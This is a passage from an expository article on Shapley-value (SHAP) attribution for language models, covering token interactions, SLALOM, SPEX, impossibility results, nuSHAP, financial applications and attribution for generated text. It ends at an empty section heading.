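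In the same experiment, one of the trained BERT models gave 2.5 to both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". If the output stays at 2.5 for any number of copies and is 0 for an empty text, SHAP must give each of $k$ copies a score of $2.5/k$, because of symmetry and completeness. A single "perfect" then gets 2.5, and each of ten gets 0.25. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern when they ran KernelSHAP on BERT and GPT-2. The scores were higher than the 1.5 in the data for short texts and lower for long ones. These scores describe the model accurately, since it had not learned the rule, but a researcher who used them to find out how much "perfect" matters in the data would get a different answer for each length of text.

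### A value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose an explanation that has the same form as attention. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, assigns each token $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$, and predicts the log-odds as

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

A token's value is the output for a text consisting of that token alone. Its importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present, and only differences in importance between tokens affect the output.

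The BERT model above gave 2.5 to "perfect", −2.6 to "worst" and 0.0 to "worst perfect". With equal importances, SLALOM predicts ½ × 2.5 + ½ × (−2.6) = −0.05 for the pair. An additive model does much worse, even with a separate weight for each position. A second "perfect" added nothing to the first, so the word's weight in second position has to be 0, and the prediction for "worst perfect" is −2.6. (The paper prints 2.6, which is the prediction for the opposite order.)

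Importances need not be equal. Suppose "nice" alone scores 2, "awful" alone scores −2, and "awful nice" scores −1. The weight on "awful" must then be 3/4, because 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1. "Awful" is therefore more important than "nice" by ln 3, or about 1.1. SLALOM then predicts an output of −0.4 for "awful nice nice", with weights of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

SLALOM uses a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest values, so it cannot reproduce the score of "not good", which was lower than the score of either word alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method works token by token and does not cover the meaning of phrases. It therefore corrects the problems caused by averaging but not those caused by negation and idiom.

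On the artificial dataset, SLALOM matched BERT's outputs with 53% to 72% less error than a linear model, depending on the number of layers. For GPT-2 the reduction was only 11% to 34%. In a test on natural text, the researchers removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output. One version of SLALOM had up to 70% less error than the best competitor. They had fitted this version to texts with up to five tokens missing, which is nearly the same task, whereas KernelSHAP must also match almost empty texts. However, LIME also focuses on lightly edited texts and did worse, so the form of the explanation probably accounts for part of the gain. With 5,000 model runs, this version of SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6.

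### Interaction scores

The other remedy keeps the one score per token and adds scores for groups. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction index is

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much the effect of adding $i$ changes when $j$ is already there. The index averages this over the sets of other tokens that could be present.

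Three hypothetical screening models each raise the log-odds of rejection by 1.2 when an application contains both "unqualified" and "unlicensed". The first adds 0.6 for each word, the second adds 1.2 if at least one of the words appears, and the third adds 1.2 only if both appear.

| Model | Output for one word | Output for both | SHAP score of each | Interaction | Drop if one word goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
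| Additive | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Either is enough | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 1.2 |

The models have identical SHAP scores but would respond quite differently to a corrected application. Their interaction scores differ. A negative score here means the words are redundant, and a positive score means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

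Scoring pairs of words is not always enough. If a model reacts to "no law degree" only when all three words are present, each of the three pairs gets an interaction score of half the effect. The pair scores split up an effect that belongs to the whole phrase, much as SHAP splits the effect of a pair between single words.

The interactions an analyst finds also depend on the choice of output scale, such as probability or log-odds. When a model is nearly certain, removing one of two redundant cues may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives this example in a study of seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on both scales. For planted rules with known answers, log-odds recovered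 "either is enough" interactions more reliably when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but did worse on "both needed" interactions. On natural text, neither scale was consistently better.

### Finding the few large interactions

A 300-token application contains 44,850 pairs of tokens and about 20 billion groups of five. Methods that examine every group become impractical beyond roughly 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the large interactions without listing the others. In its opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

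SPEX rewrites the value function as a Fourier sum,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T) .$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ is large if the output depends strongly on whether an even or an odd number of the tokens in $T$ are present. If the text has only two tokens, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of their interaction score. SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that those few belong to small groups of tokens.

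The program then chooses which tokens to mask so that the model's outputs reveal sums of coefficients. It sorts the coefficients into sums in three random ways, so each coefficient contributes to three sums. Because large coefficients are rare, many sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the group of tokens it belongs to, the program repeats the measurement with shifted masks, in which certain tokens switch between present and absent. Each shift either reverses the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which tokens are in the group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a method normally used to recover messages from noisy channels. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which may leave a single large coefficient in those sums, and continues until it finds no more.

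In the main experiments this took 16,128 model runs for a text of about ten words and 43,008 for one of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Kang and colleagues then masked words at random 10,000 times per text and used each explanation to predict the model's outputs. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. The results for a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews were as follows.

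| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SHAP's predictions for long reviews were far worse than always guessing the average. Interactions between words cannot fully explain this, because LIME also gives one score per word and still reached 0.59. A random mask removes about half the words, and KernelSHAP's regression gives such texts the least weight. Sampling error may also contribute, since a prediction for a long review sums hundreds of SHAP scores.

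The table also gives reason not to expect too much from interactions. On the longest texts in each of three datasets, SPEX's $R^2$ was only 0.09 to 0.12 higher than LIME's, and SPEX left 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained.

Interactions can nevertheless suggest what went wrong in a particular answer. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle, then asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

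A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX scored many words in the sentence about physical strain as harmful, even though that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a single case, but it tests the explanation against the model's behavior.

Tens of thousands of runs per text are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a regularity in the interactions. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. On film reviews and image captions, removing one member from a large interaction left another large interaction more than 80% of the time.

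ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the model, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are sums of small decision trees, which learn nested patterns well. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on reviews of 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. On average, it predicted the model's outputs on masked text 15% to 25% better than an additive model fitted to the same runs. Removing the words it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the additive model selected.

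The savings depend on large interactions containing smaller ones, and the trees did poorly in simulations where they did not. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores, and a rejected applicant could do little with a list of 200 coefficients.

### Dividing one output or predicting others

Someone could object that all these tests check SHAP for a property that Shapley never claimed for his rule. The rule divides a result among the players and does not require their contributions to be independent. In the kayak example, Alice's credit is 3⅙ km out of 9, which leaves 5⅚ km for Bob and Carol. Without her they would cover 7 km, but nobody would conclude from this that the division was wrong.

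The objection is largely correct. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values do not approximate the model near the input. Kang and colleagues, whose results look worst for SHAP, call those results unsurprising because Shapley values are meant to sum to the output, not to predict the output when tokens are masked. Leemann and colleagues' theorem does not contradict SHAP's division of the output among tokens, because it rules out any single additive model that is right for every text, whereas SHAP calculates new scores for each text. Completeness holds for a transformer as it does for any other function.

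The scores can also identify influential tokens. Leemann and colleagues deleted the highest-scored tokens first and measured how far the output fell, on a scale where higher is better. On film reviews, SHAP averaged 0.868 and the best version of SLALOM averaged 0.866. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 0.854 and 0.801. So a method can rank tokens well and still be poor at predicting how much the output will change.

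But the objection holds only for people who want nothing more than a division of the output among the tokens. Lundberg and Lee present the scores as an additive model of the output, with a switch for each token, so people will naturally take a score of 0.6 to mean that the output would fall by 0.6 without the token. That was true for only one of the three screening models above. An applicant who sees 0.6 next to both "unqualified" and "unlicensed" knows how SHAP divided the 1.2 between them, but not whether correcting one of the two would remove all of the 1.2, half of it or none.

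## What a SHAP score does and does not imply about the model

A positive SHAP score seems to mean that more of the feature would raise the model's output, and a score of zero seems to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Researchers draw such conclusions in practice. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

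A positive SHAP score does not imply that adding the word raises the model's output. In "not good", "good" had a positive score although adding it to "not" lowered the output. Nor does a score of zero imply that the word has no effect, since zero can be the average of large effects in opposite directions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the model, nobody can rely on SHAP scores to answer such questions better than a guess would.

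### Scores and nearby inputs

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay the same. Applicants need to know this when deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, which the literature calls recourse. The same question arises when auditors check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, to predict disease.

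The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them. One is completeness, measured here against the average output over the baseline. The other is linearity, in a slightly different sense from Shapley's axiom. If the model is additive, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature must get the score it would get if its own part $f_j$ were the whole model. For an additive model, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

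$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j),$$

where $X$ is a random input from the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest values over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and a rule that always rejects has 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the model gives two numbers that sum to 1. According to the theorem, a rule that uses the scores can do no better:

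$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

This holds under two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any model in it, the class also contains models that behave the same way near the input but continue elsewhere along straight lines of any slope. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere, and SHAP gives the right answer for them.

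A one-feature model is enough to follow the proof. Suppose a model $f$ rates applicants by years of experience, where higher outputs are better and the baseline is zero years. For an applicant with five years, completeness requires the SHAP score to be $f(5) - f(0)$. The following three models all output 0 for no experience and 1 for five years, so the SHAP score is 1 for all three.

| Model | Output at 4 years | At 5 years | At 6 years |
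|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Levels off after three years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Peaks at three years, then falls | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Another year of experience helps the applicant in the first model, makes no difference in the second and hurts in the third. The score can just as easily change while the model's behaviour around five years stays the same. If the first model gave 1 instead of 0 to people without experience but was unchanged between four and six years, the score would drop to zero, even though the output would still rise with each year in that range.

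The general proof uses the same freedom. It takes two models with any two kinds of behaviour near the input and extends each with a straight line outside that neighbourhood. Changing the line's slope changes the model's average output over the baseline, which can give the feature any chosen score, so the two models can have identical scores. Any rule based on the score then rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

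A method that uses only the model's behaviour near the input avoids this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient, though useless for many other purposes, always shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are defined by the worst case, so a rule that fails for one strange model counts as no better than guessing, even if it works for every network anyone has trained. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

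Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance, using very simple models. One family is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at the input $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$, while the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. When $a = 1$, the score is −0.64, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time for a range of such models and baselines, but their proof works only if the baseline's average is zero.

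The theorem also assumes continuous features, whereas tokens are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but do not write it out. For text, part of the conclusion is obvious without a proof. If an application contains "2019" and the baseline replaces it with a mask, SHAP never runs the model with "2021" in that position. Two models that treat "2021" in opposite ways can therefore have the same scores for this application. SHAP does run the model on the application without "2019", but the score need not reveal the effect of deleting the date, as the three screening models with identical scores for "unqualified" and "unlicensed" showed.

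### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case occurs in networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples at random.

They established the correct answers by running the networks. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, with values up to 10% of the feature's range above or below the original. For recourse, they tested whether the higher values gave a higher average output than the lower ones. For spurious features, they tested whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores, using 40 different thresholds.

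SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The results on tables are more informative than those on images. Most of the tabular datasets had roughly ten features, and KernelSHAP sampled 500 subsets for each estimate, so estimation error probably accounts for little of the failure. For the images, each feature was a single pixel, but the researchers used a faster version of SHAP that blocks out whole groups of pixels. Its poor predictions about single pixels are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence about exact Shapley values.

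The experiments included no language models. They also tested only small changes to the input, whereas SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far from it. SHAP might give better answers about what would happen if a feature were missing altogether, because that question is closer to what it measures. Leemann and colleagues' deletion tests, in which SHAP ranked influential words well, are consistent with this.

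### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state their question exactly and then run the model on the inputs the question is about. An applicant who wonders whether the date hurt her can replace "2019" with "2021" and compare the two outputs. This takes one extra run and doesn't require interpreting a score.

Broader questions take more runs, but some can still be answered with guarantees. Suppose the output changes by at most the same percentage as the feature, and an auditor asks whether changing the feature by up to 5% can ever move the output by 1%. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, because moving it by 1% takes at least a 1% change in the feature. Testing eleven random values from the range would then detect a difference with a probability of at least 91%, and a model whose output doesn't depend on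 the feature would never trigger a false alarm.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change at once. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90%. Searching blindly through all possible rewordings of a 300-token application is therefore hopeless. Repeated runs work best when the auditor already suspects something specific, such as that the applicant's name matters, and attribution scores might still help to suggest what to test.

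### A student with one activity

The theorem's models can look contrived, and its proof does not require a particular classifier to be exhibited. João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang work with classifiers small enough for a reader to check every number. Their example in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) is a college's model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It bases the prediction on whether she is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban home, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for the remaining arts students, and none for those in humanities or sciences.

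Consider an honours student from an urban home who studies science, for whom the model predicts one activity. The prediction changes if her honours status changes, but no change to her home or subject can alter it while that status stays the same.

To calculate the SHAP scores, Marques-Silva and Huang define $v(S)$ as the average prediction over all combinations of the facts outside $S$, with each combination weighted equally. The table shows what happens to this average when her honours status becomes known.

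| Facts already known | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.417 | 1 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.667 | 1 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| Science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban home and science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes sum to zero, so the only fact that determines the prediction gets a score of 0, while her urban home gets 0.083 and her subject gets −0.5.

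If the model instead predicts three and two activities for the arts students without honours, her honours status gets 0.278, her home 0.028 and her subject −0.222, so honours status now ranks as the most important fact. The predictions for honours students have not changed, and the new ones are for a group she does not belong to. The theorem relies on the same weakness, which is that the scores depend on what the model does far from the input.

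### What counts as relevant

Marques-Silva and Huang generalise the example with a definition from logic. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if none of its features can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the student, the only abductive explanation is her honours status, so her home and subject are irrelevant.

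Huang and Marques-Silva first reported that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that this happens for Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables. Their early examples were classifiers, so SHAP had to treat class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) avoid this possible objection in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* by using models that output real numbers. Their smallest example has two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it is $1 + 2\alpha$ if the second feature is 1 and $1 - 6\alpha$ if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature gets a score of 0 and the second gets $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. They also construct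 versions in which the output cannot change abruptly.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables to find out how common the problem is. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by Marques-Silva (2026), gives the counts. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions, and a relevant feature scores zero in 11.9%. These percentages make the problem look more frequent than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Among the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input, there are 105,184 cases of the first kind (about 10%) and 43,008 of the second (about 4%).

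SHAP's defenders can reply that "irrelevant" is misleading. The student's subject does affect the model, since arts students without honours get very different predictions. Learning that she studies science therefore changes what one should expect the model to predict, if one doesn't know she is an honours student. SHAP averages such changes over states of partial knowledge, and −0.5 is the correct average. The most common complaint in the talk, that some irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, applies to 99.7% of the functions, so it mostly shows that the two definitions measure different things.

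The zero for honours status is harder to defend. A student can change the model's prediction only by changing her honours status, yet SHAP gives that a score of zero. If she relied on the scores, she would try changing her subject instead, which would not affect the prediction.

### nuSHAP

Marques-Silva does not blame Shapley's theory for these results. He blames the value function, and proposes another:

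$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The scores are still Shapley values, but irrelevant features now always get zero. For the student, a set of features has a value of 1 if it contains her honours status and 0 otherwise. Honours status therefore gets a score of 1 and the other two features get 0, whatever the model predicts for arts students.

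Checking a guarantee against all possible inputs is impractical for a complex model, so Marques-Silva's program, nuSHAP, checks it only against a sample, such as the training data. A set of features passes if every example in the sample that shares those features has the same prediction. The program then estimates the Shapley values by sampling. With the settings in the talk, each estimate is within 0.0015 of the exact value with at least 98.5% probability.

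Marques-Silva compared the two programs' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0.00 on handwritten digits. He concludes that SHAP's results are of very poor quality. The comparison alone does not justify this, because it shows only that two methods with different value functions disagree. The measure is also strict, since two rankings with the same top five features in reverse order have an overlap of just 0.42.

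Marques-Silva calls nuSHAP a prototype, and the comparison included no language models. Both versions of the guarantee would have problems with text. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible text, letting even a few tokens vary may allow some unlikely wording to reverse the decision. Nearly all the tokens would then have to stay fixed, so nearly all would count as relevant. If the guarantee only has to hold in a sample, an applicant's rare surname could "guarantee" her rejection because nobody else in the sample shares it. The scores also do not measure how much a token changed the log-odds, which is often what people want from SHAP.

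### The defence from finance

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, argue that Shapley values suit financial text because they preserve properties that analysts expect. Chen and Guo use baseline Shapley values. The analyst writes a neutral text and chooses which phrases to treat as players, and the program swaps those phrases between the neutral text and the real one.

One example uses FinBERT, a version of BERT that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. It rates a report of "strong earnings for this quarter" 0.94 and the neutral text −0.04. The SHAP scores are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". When "stable" replaces "strong", the rating falls to 0.87, and the scores are 0.57 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings".

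Chen and Guo prove several statements about such scores:

- If a phrase never lowers the output compared with its neutral replacement, whatever the other phrases are, its score is not negative.
- If one word always gives at least as high an output as another in the same place, its score is at least as high.
- If a phrase always raises one model's output by at least as much as another's, its score is at least as high in the first model.

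The proofs are short because a Shapley value is a weighted average of changes in the output. If none of the changes is negative, the average cannot be negative. Chen and Guo also acknowledge that there is no such rule for comparing one feature in one model with a different feature in another.

These results are useful, because an attribution method that gave a negative score to a phrase that always raises the output would be hard to trust. They are also compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Each proof starts from the model's behaviour and draws a conclusion about the score, whereas the theorem concerns inferring behaviour from scores, which is what users want to do.

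Chen and Guo sometimes reason in the wrong direction, from the scores to the model's behavior. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scores 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they cite one of their axioms to conclude that gross margin matters more to the model. The axiom implies that gross margin would score higher if it had the larger effect in every context, but they don't check whether it does.

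Another example lists all the outputs, so a reader can check the SHAP scores against them. A model classifies the fintech company Upstart by sector from a sentence that may contain "AI", "lending", both or neither. The probability of "technology" is 0.24 with neither word, 0.82 with "AI" alone, 0.05 with "lending" alone and 0.56 with both. "AI" raises the probability with or without "lending", and its score of 0.55 is a fair summary. But with only two phrases, a reader can see each word's effect directly from the four outputs, including how much it depends on the other word.

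Their largest test applies the method to the risk sections of companies' annual reports, which ChatGPT-5.2 rated from 0 to 10. Each player was a main heading together with all the text below it. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed, received a 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points, and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. Removing the headings with the highest scores changed the rating much more than removing those with the lowest, which is direct evidence that the ranking reflects the model's behaviour.

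The agreement with the bank's later history is weaker evidence. The model was released long after the bank failed, so its training data may have covered the collapse, and it also gave a 10 to Wells Fargo, which did not collapse. Chen and Guo apply a standard of plausibility when they add that a negative score for a risk heading would be unreasonable because all such headings describe risks. If one of those sections lowered the model's rating, a faithful score for it would be negative.

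Their first theorem does let us infer from a phrase's positive score that the phrase raised the output when added to at least one combination of the other phrases, since otherwise the average could not be positive. We cannot tell from the score whether that combination is the text the company published.

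## Applying SHAP to generated text

A screening model returns one number for each application, but a chatbot that writes the rejection letter produces several hundred tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Computing SHAP scores for the letter therefore requires first choosing which number to explain, which text to leave unchanged and which parts of the text to score.

### One token at a time

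The easiest output to explain is a single token. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Christoph Molnar argues that a large language model is just a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 of them for GPT-5. In his example, the prompt is "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which the tokenizer splits into eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of −1.02, or about 36%. With the log probability of "No" as the value function, SHAP assigns a score to each of the eight prompt tokens in the usual way.

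SHAP works well on generated text when a single token is the answer, such as "yes" or "no" to whether to invite an applicant, or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The previous sections then apply unchanged, including their points about interactions and baselines.

A reply of six tokens involves six predictions, so Molnar's method gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores, one for each input word at each prediction. It explains "No" first, then appends it to the input and leaves it in place while explaining the next token. Adding a word's six scores gives its score for the whole reply, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and Shapley values are linear.

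Molnar's view therefore extends beyond single tokens, but it explains only the exact wording. If the model writes "No, this is Patrick", the total includes the choice of "No" over "Nope" and the choice to add a comma. These choices are irrelevant to a user who wants to know why the answer was negative.

Molnar also notes two practical obstacles. Some closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude, do not provide log probabilities, and computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model.

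### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things:

- the model score to explain, such as a token's probability, its log probability or its logit (the raw score before softmax);
- what stays fixed;
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole passage;
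- the process that generates the text, which may run from left to right or fill in masked positions in some other order;
- the features that can receive credit.

Nguyen calls these five choices an Attribution Contract. In the main example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The same attribution method explains "noir" differently under different contracts. If all the preceding text can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make a French adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words stay fixed, most of it goes to "black". Under a third contract, the method explains the entire French sentence, so "dog" can also receive credit for "chien".

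Nguyen's example uses Integrated Gradients, but SHAP behaves similarly, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose "black" is one player, "Le chien est" is another, and the log probability of "noir" is as follows.

| Text present | Log probability of "noir" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −9.0 |
| "black" only | −6.0 |
| "Le chien est" only | −4.0 |
| Both | −0.1 |

The SHAP scores are 5.45 for "Le chien est" and 3.45 for "black". If the French words stay in place in every run, "black" is the only player and gets 3.9. The total to divide also falls from 8.9 to 3.9, because the second calculation starts from a text that already contains "Le chien est".

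Confusing the two contracts can lead a developer to investigate the wrong part of the system. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and an attribution method gives most of the credit for it to the preceding words of the summary. This shows only which words helped to predict the next token, and those are often the most recent ones. A developer who concludes that the document played no part commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To investigate the document's role, the developer should keep the summary fixed up to the invented fact and give credit only to the document.

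Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive, using 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. The answers had at most 16 tokens. When all the preceding text could receive credit, the credit was divided as follows, ignoring the signs of the scores.

| Part of the text | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat formatting | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
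| The question | 25% |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |

Much of the share for formatting went to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention but carries no content. Nguyen then kept the model's own tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. This removed the 29% and also reordered the prompt tokens. On average, only 56% of the top five stayed there, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63. Changing the score had a similar effect. The rank correlation between explanations of a token's probability and of its log probability was 0.47, although the two scores rise and fall together.

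These experiments used Integrated Gradients, so the percentages might be quite different for SHAP. They might also change with longer answers, which contain more of the model's own tokens. Applying SHAP also requires choosing a contract, because each choice changes either SHAP's value function or its set of players.

Another of Nguyen's findings applies only to Integrated Gradients. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the model sometimes switches experts, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps along the path, the scores typically left out 47% of the change in output. Keeping the same experts throughout reduced this to 17%. SHAP compares outputs directly, so these jumps don't affect its completeness.

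### Influence through earlier tokens

Keeping the generated text fixed can hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a problem states that Tom has three boxes of four pens and gives away two. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". If the first line stays in place, masking the sentence about the boxes may hardly change the probability of "10". The sentence would get a score near zero, although the model needed it to write "12".

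Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with a method called CAGE. It first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token or sentence, giving credit to both the prompt and the earlier output. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest so that the credit for each generated piece sums to one. The results form a graph whose arrows run from earlier text to later text. To find the influence of a prompt sentence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the paths. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct weights, the total influences are

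$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose 0.8 of the credit for the line "12 − 2 = 10" goes to the line "3 × 4 = 12" and 0.2 goes to the sentence about giving pens away. Of the credit for "3 × 4 = 12", 0.9 goes to the sentence about boxes and 0.1 to the sentence about giving pens away. The sentence about boxes then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the answer, but would get none if only direct influence counted. The sentence about giving pens away gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

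Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. CAGE covered the relevant sentences better than adding up direct influences did in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This measure counts a sentence as covered only if its share of the credit is within 50% of an equal split, so it is suitable only if the model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may be false. Stronger evidence comes from tests that delete the highest-scored sentences and measure the fall in the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons.

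CAGE could use SHAP, but these experiments tested five other attribution methods. With SHAP, CAGE's scores would no longer be Shapley values. They would be shares of influence instead of amounts of log probability, and a sentence that made the answer less likely would not get a negative score.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also treats a model's reasoning as both input and output. Its program removes one sentence of the prompt or the reasoning at a time and records the change in the log probability of every later sentence. One run measures a sentence's effects on everything that follows, so 50 sentences need about 50 runs. The resulting table shows which steps depend on which. However, the program can miss the importance of sentences that duplicate each other, as with the words "unqualified" and "unlicensed".

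### Comparing new answers with the original

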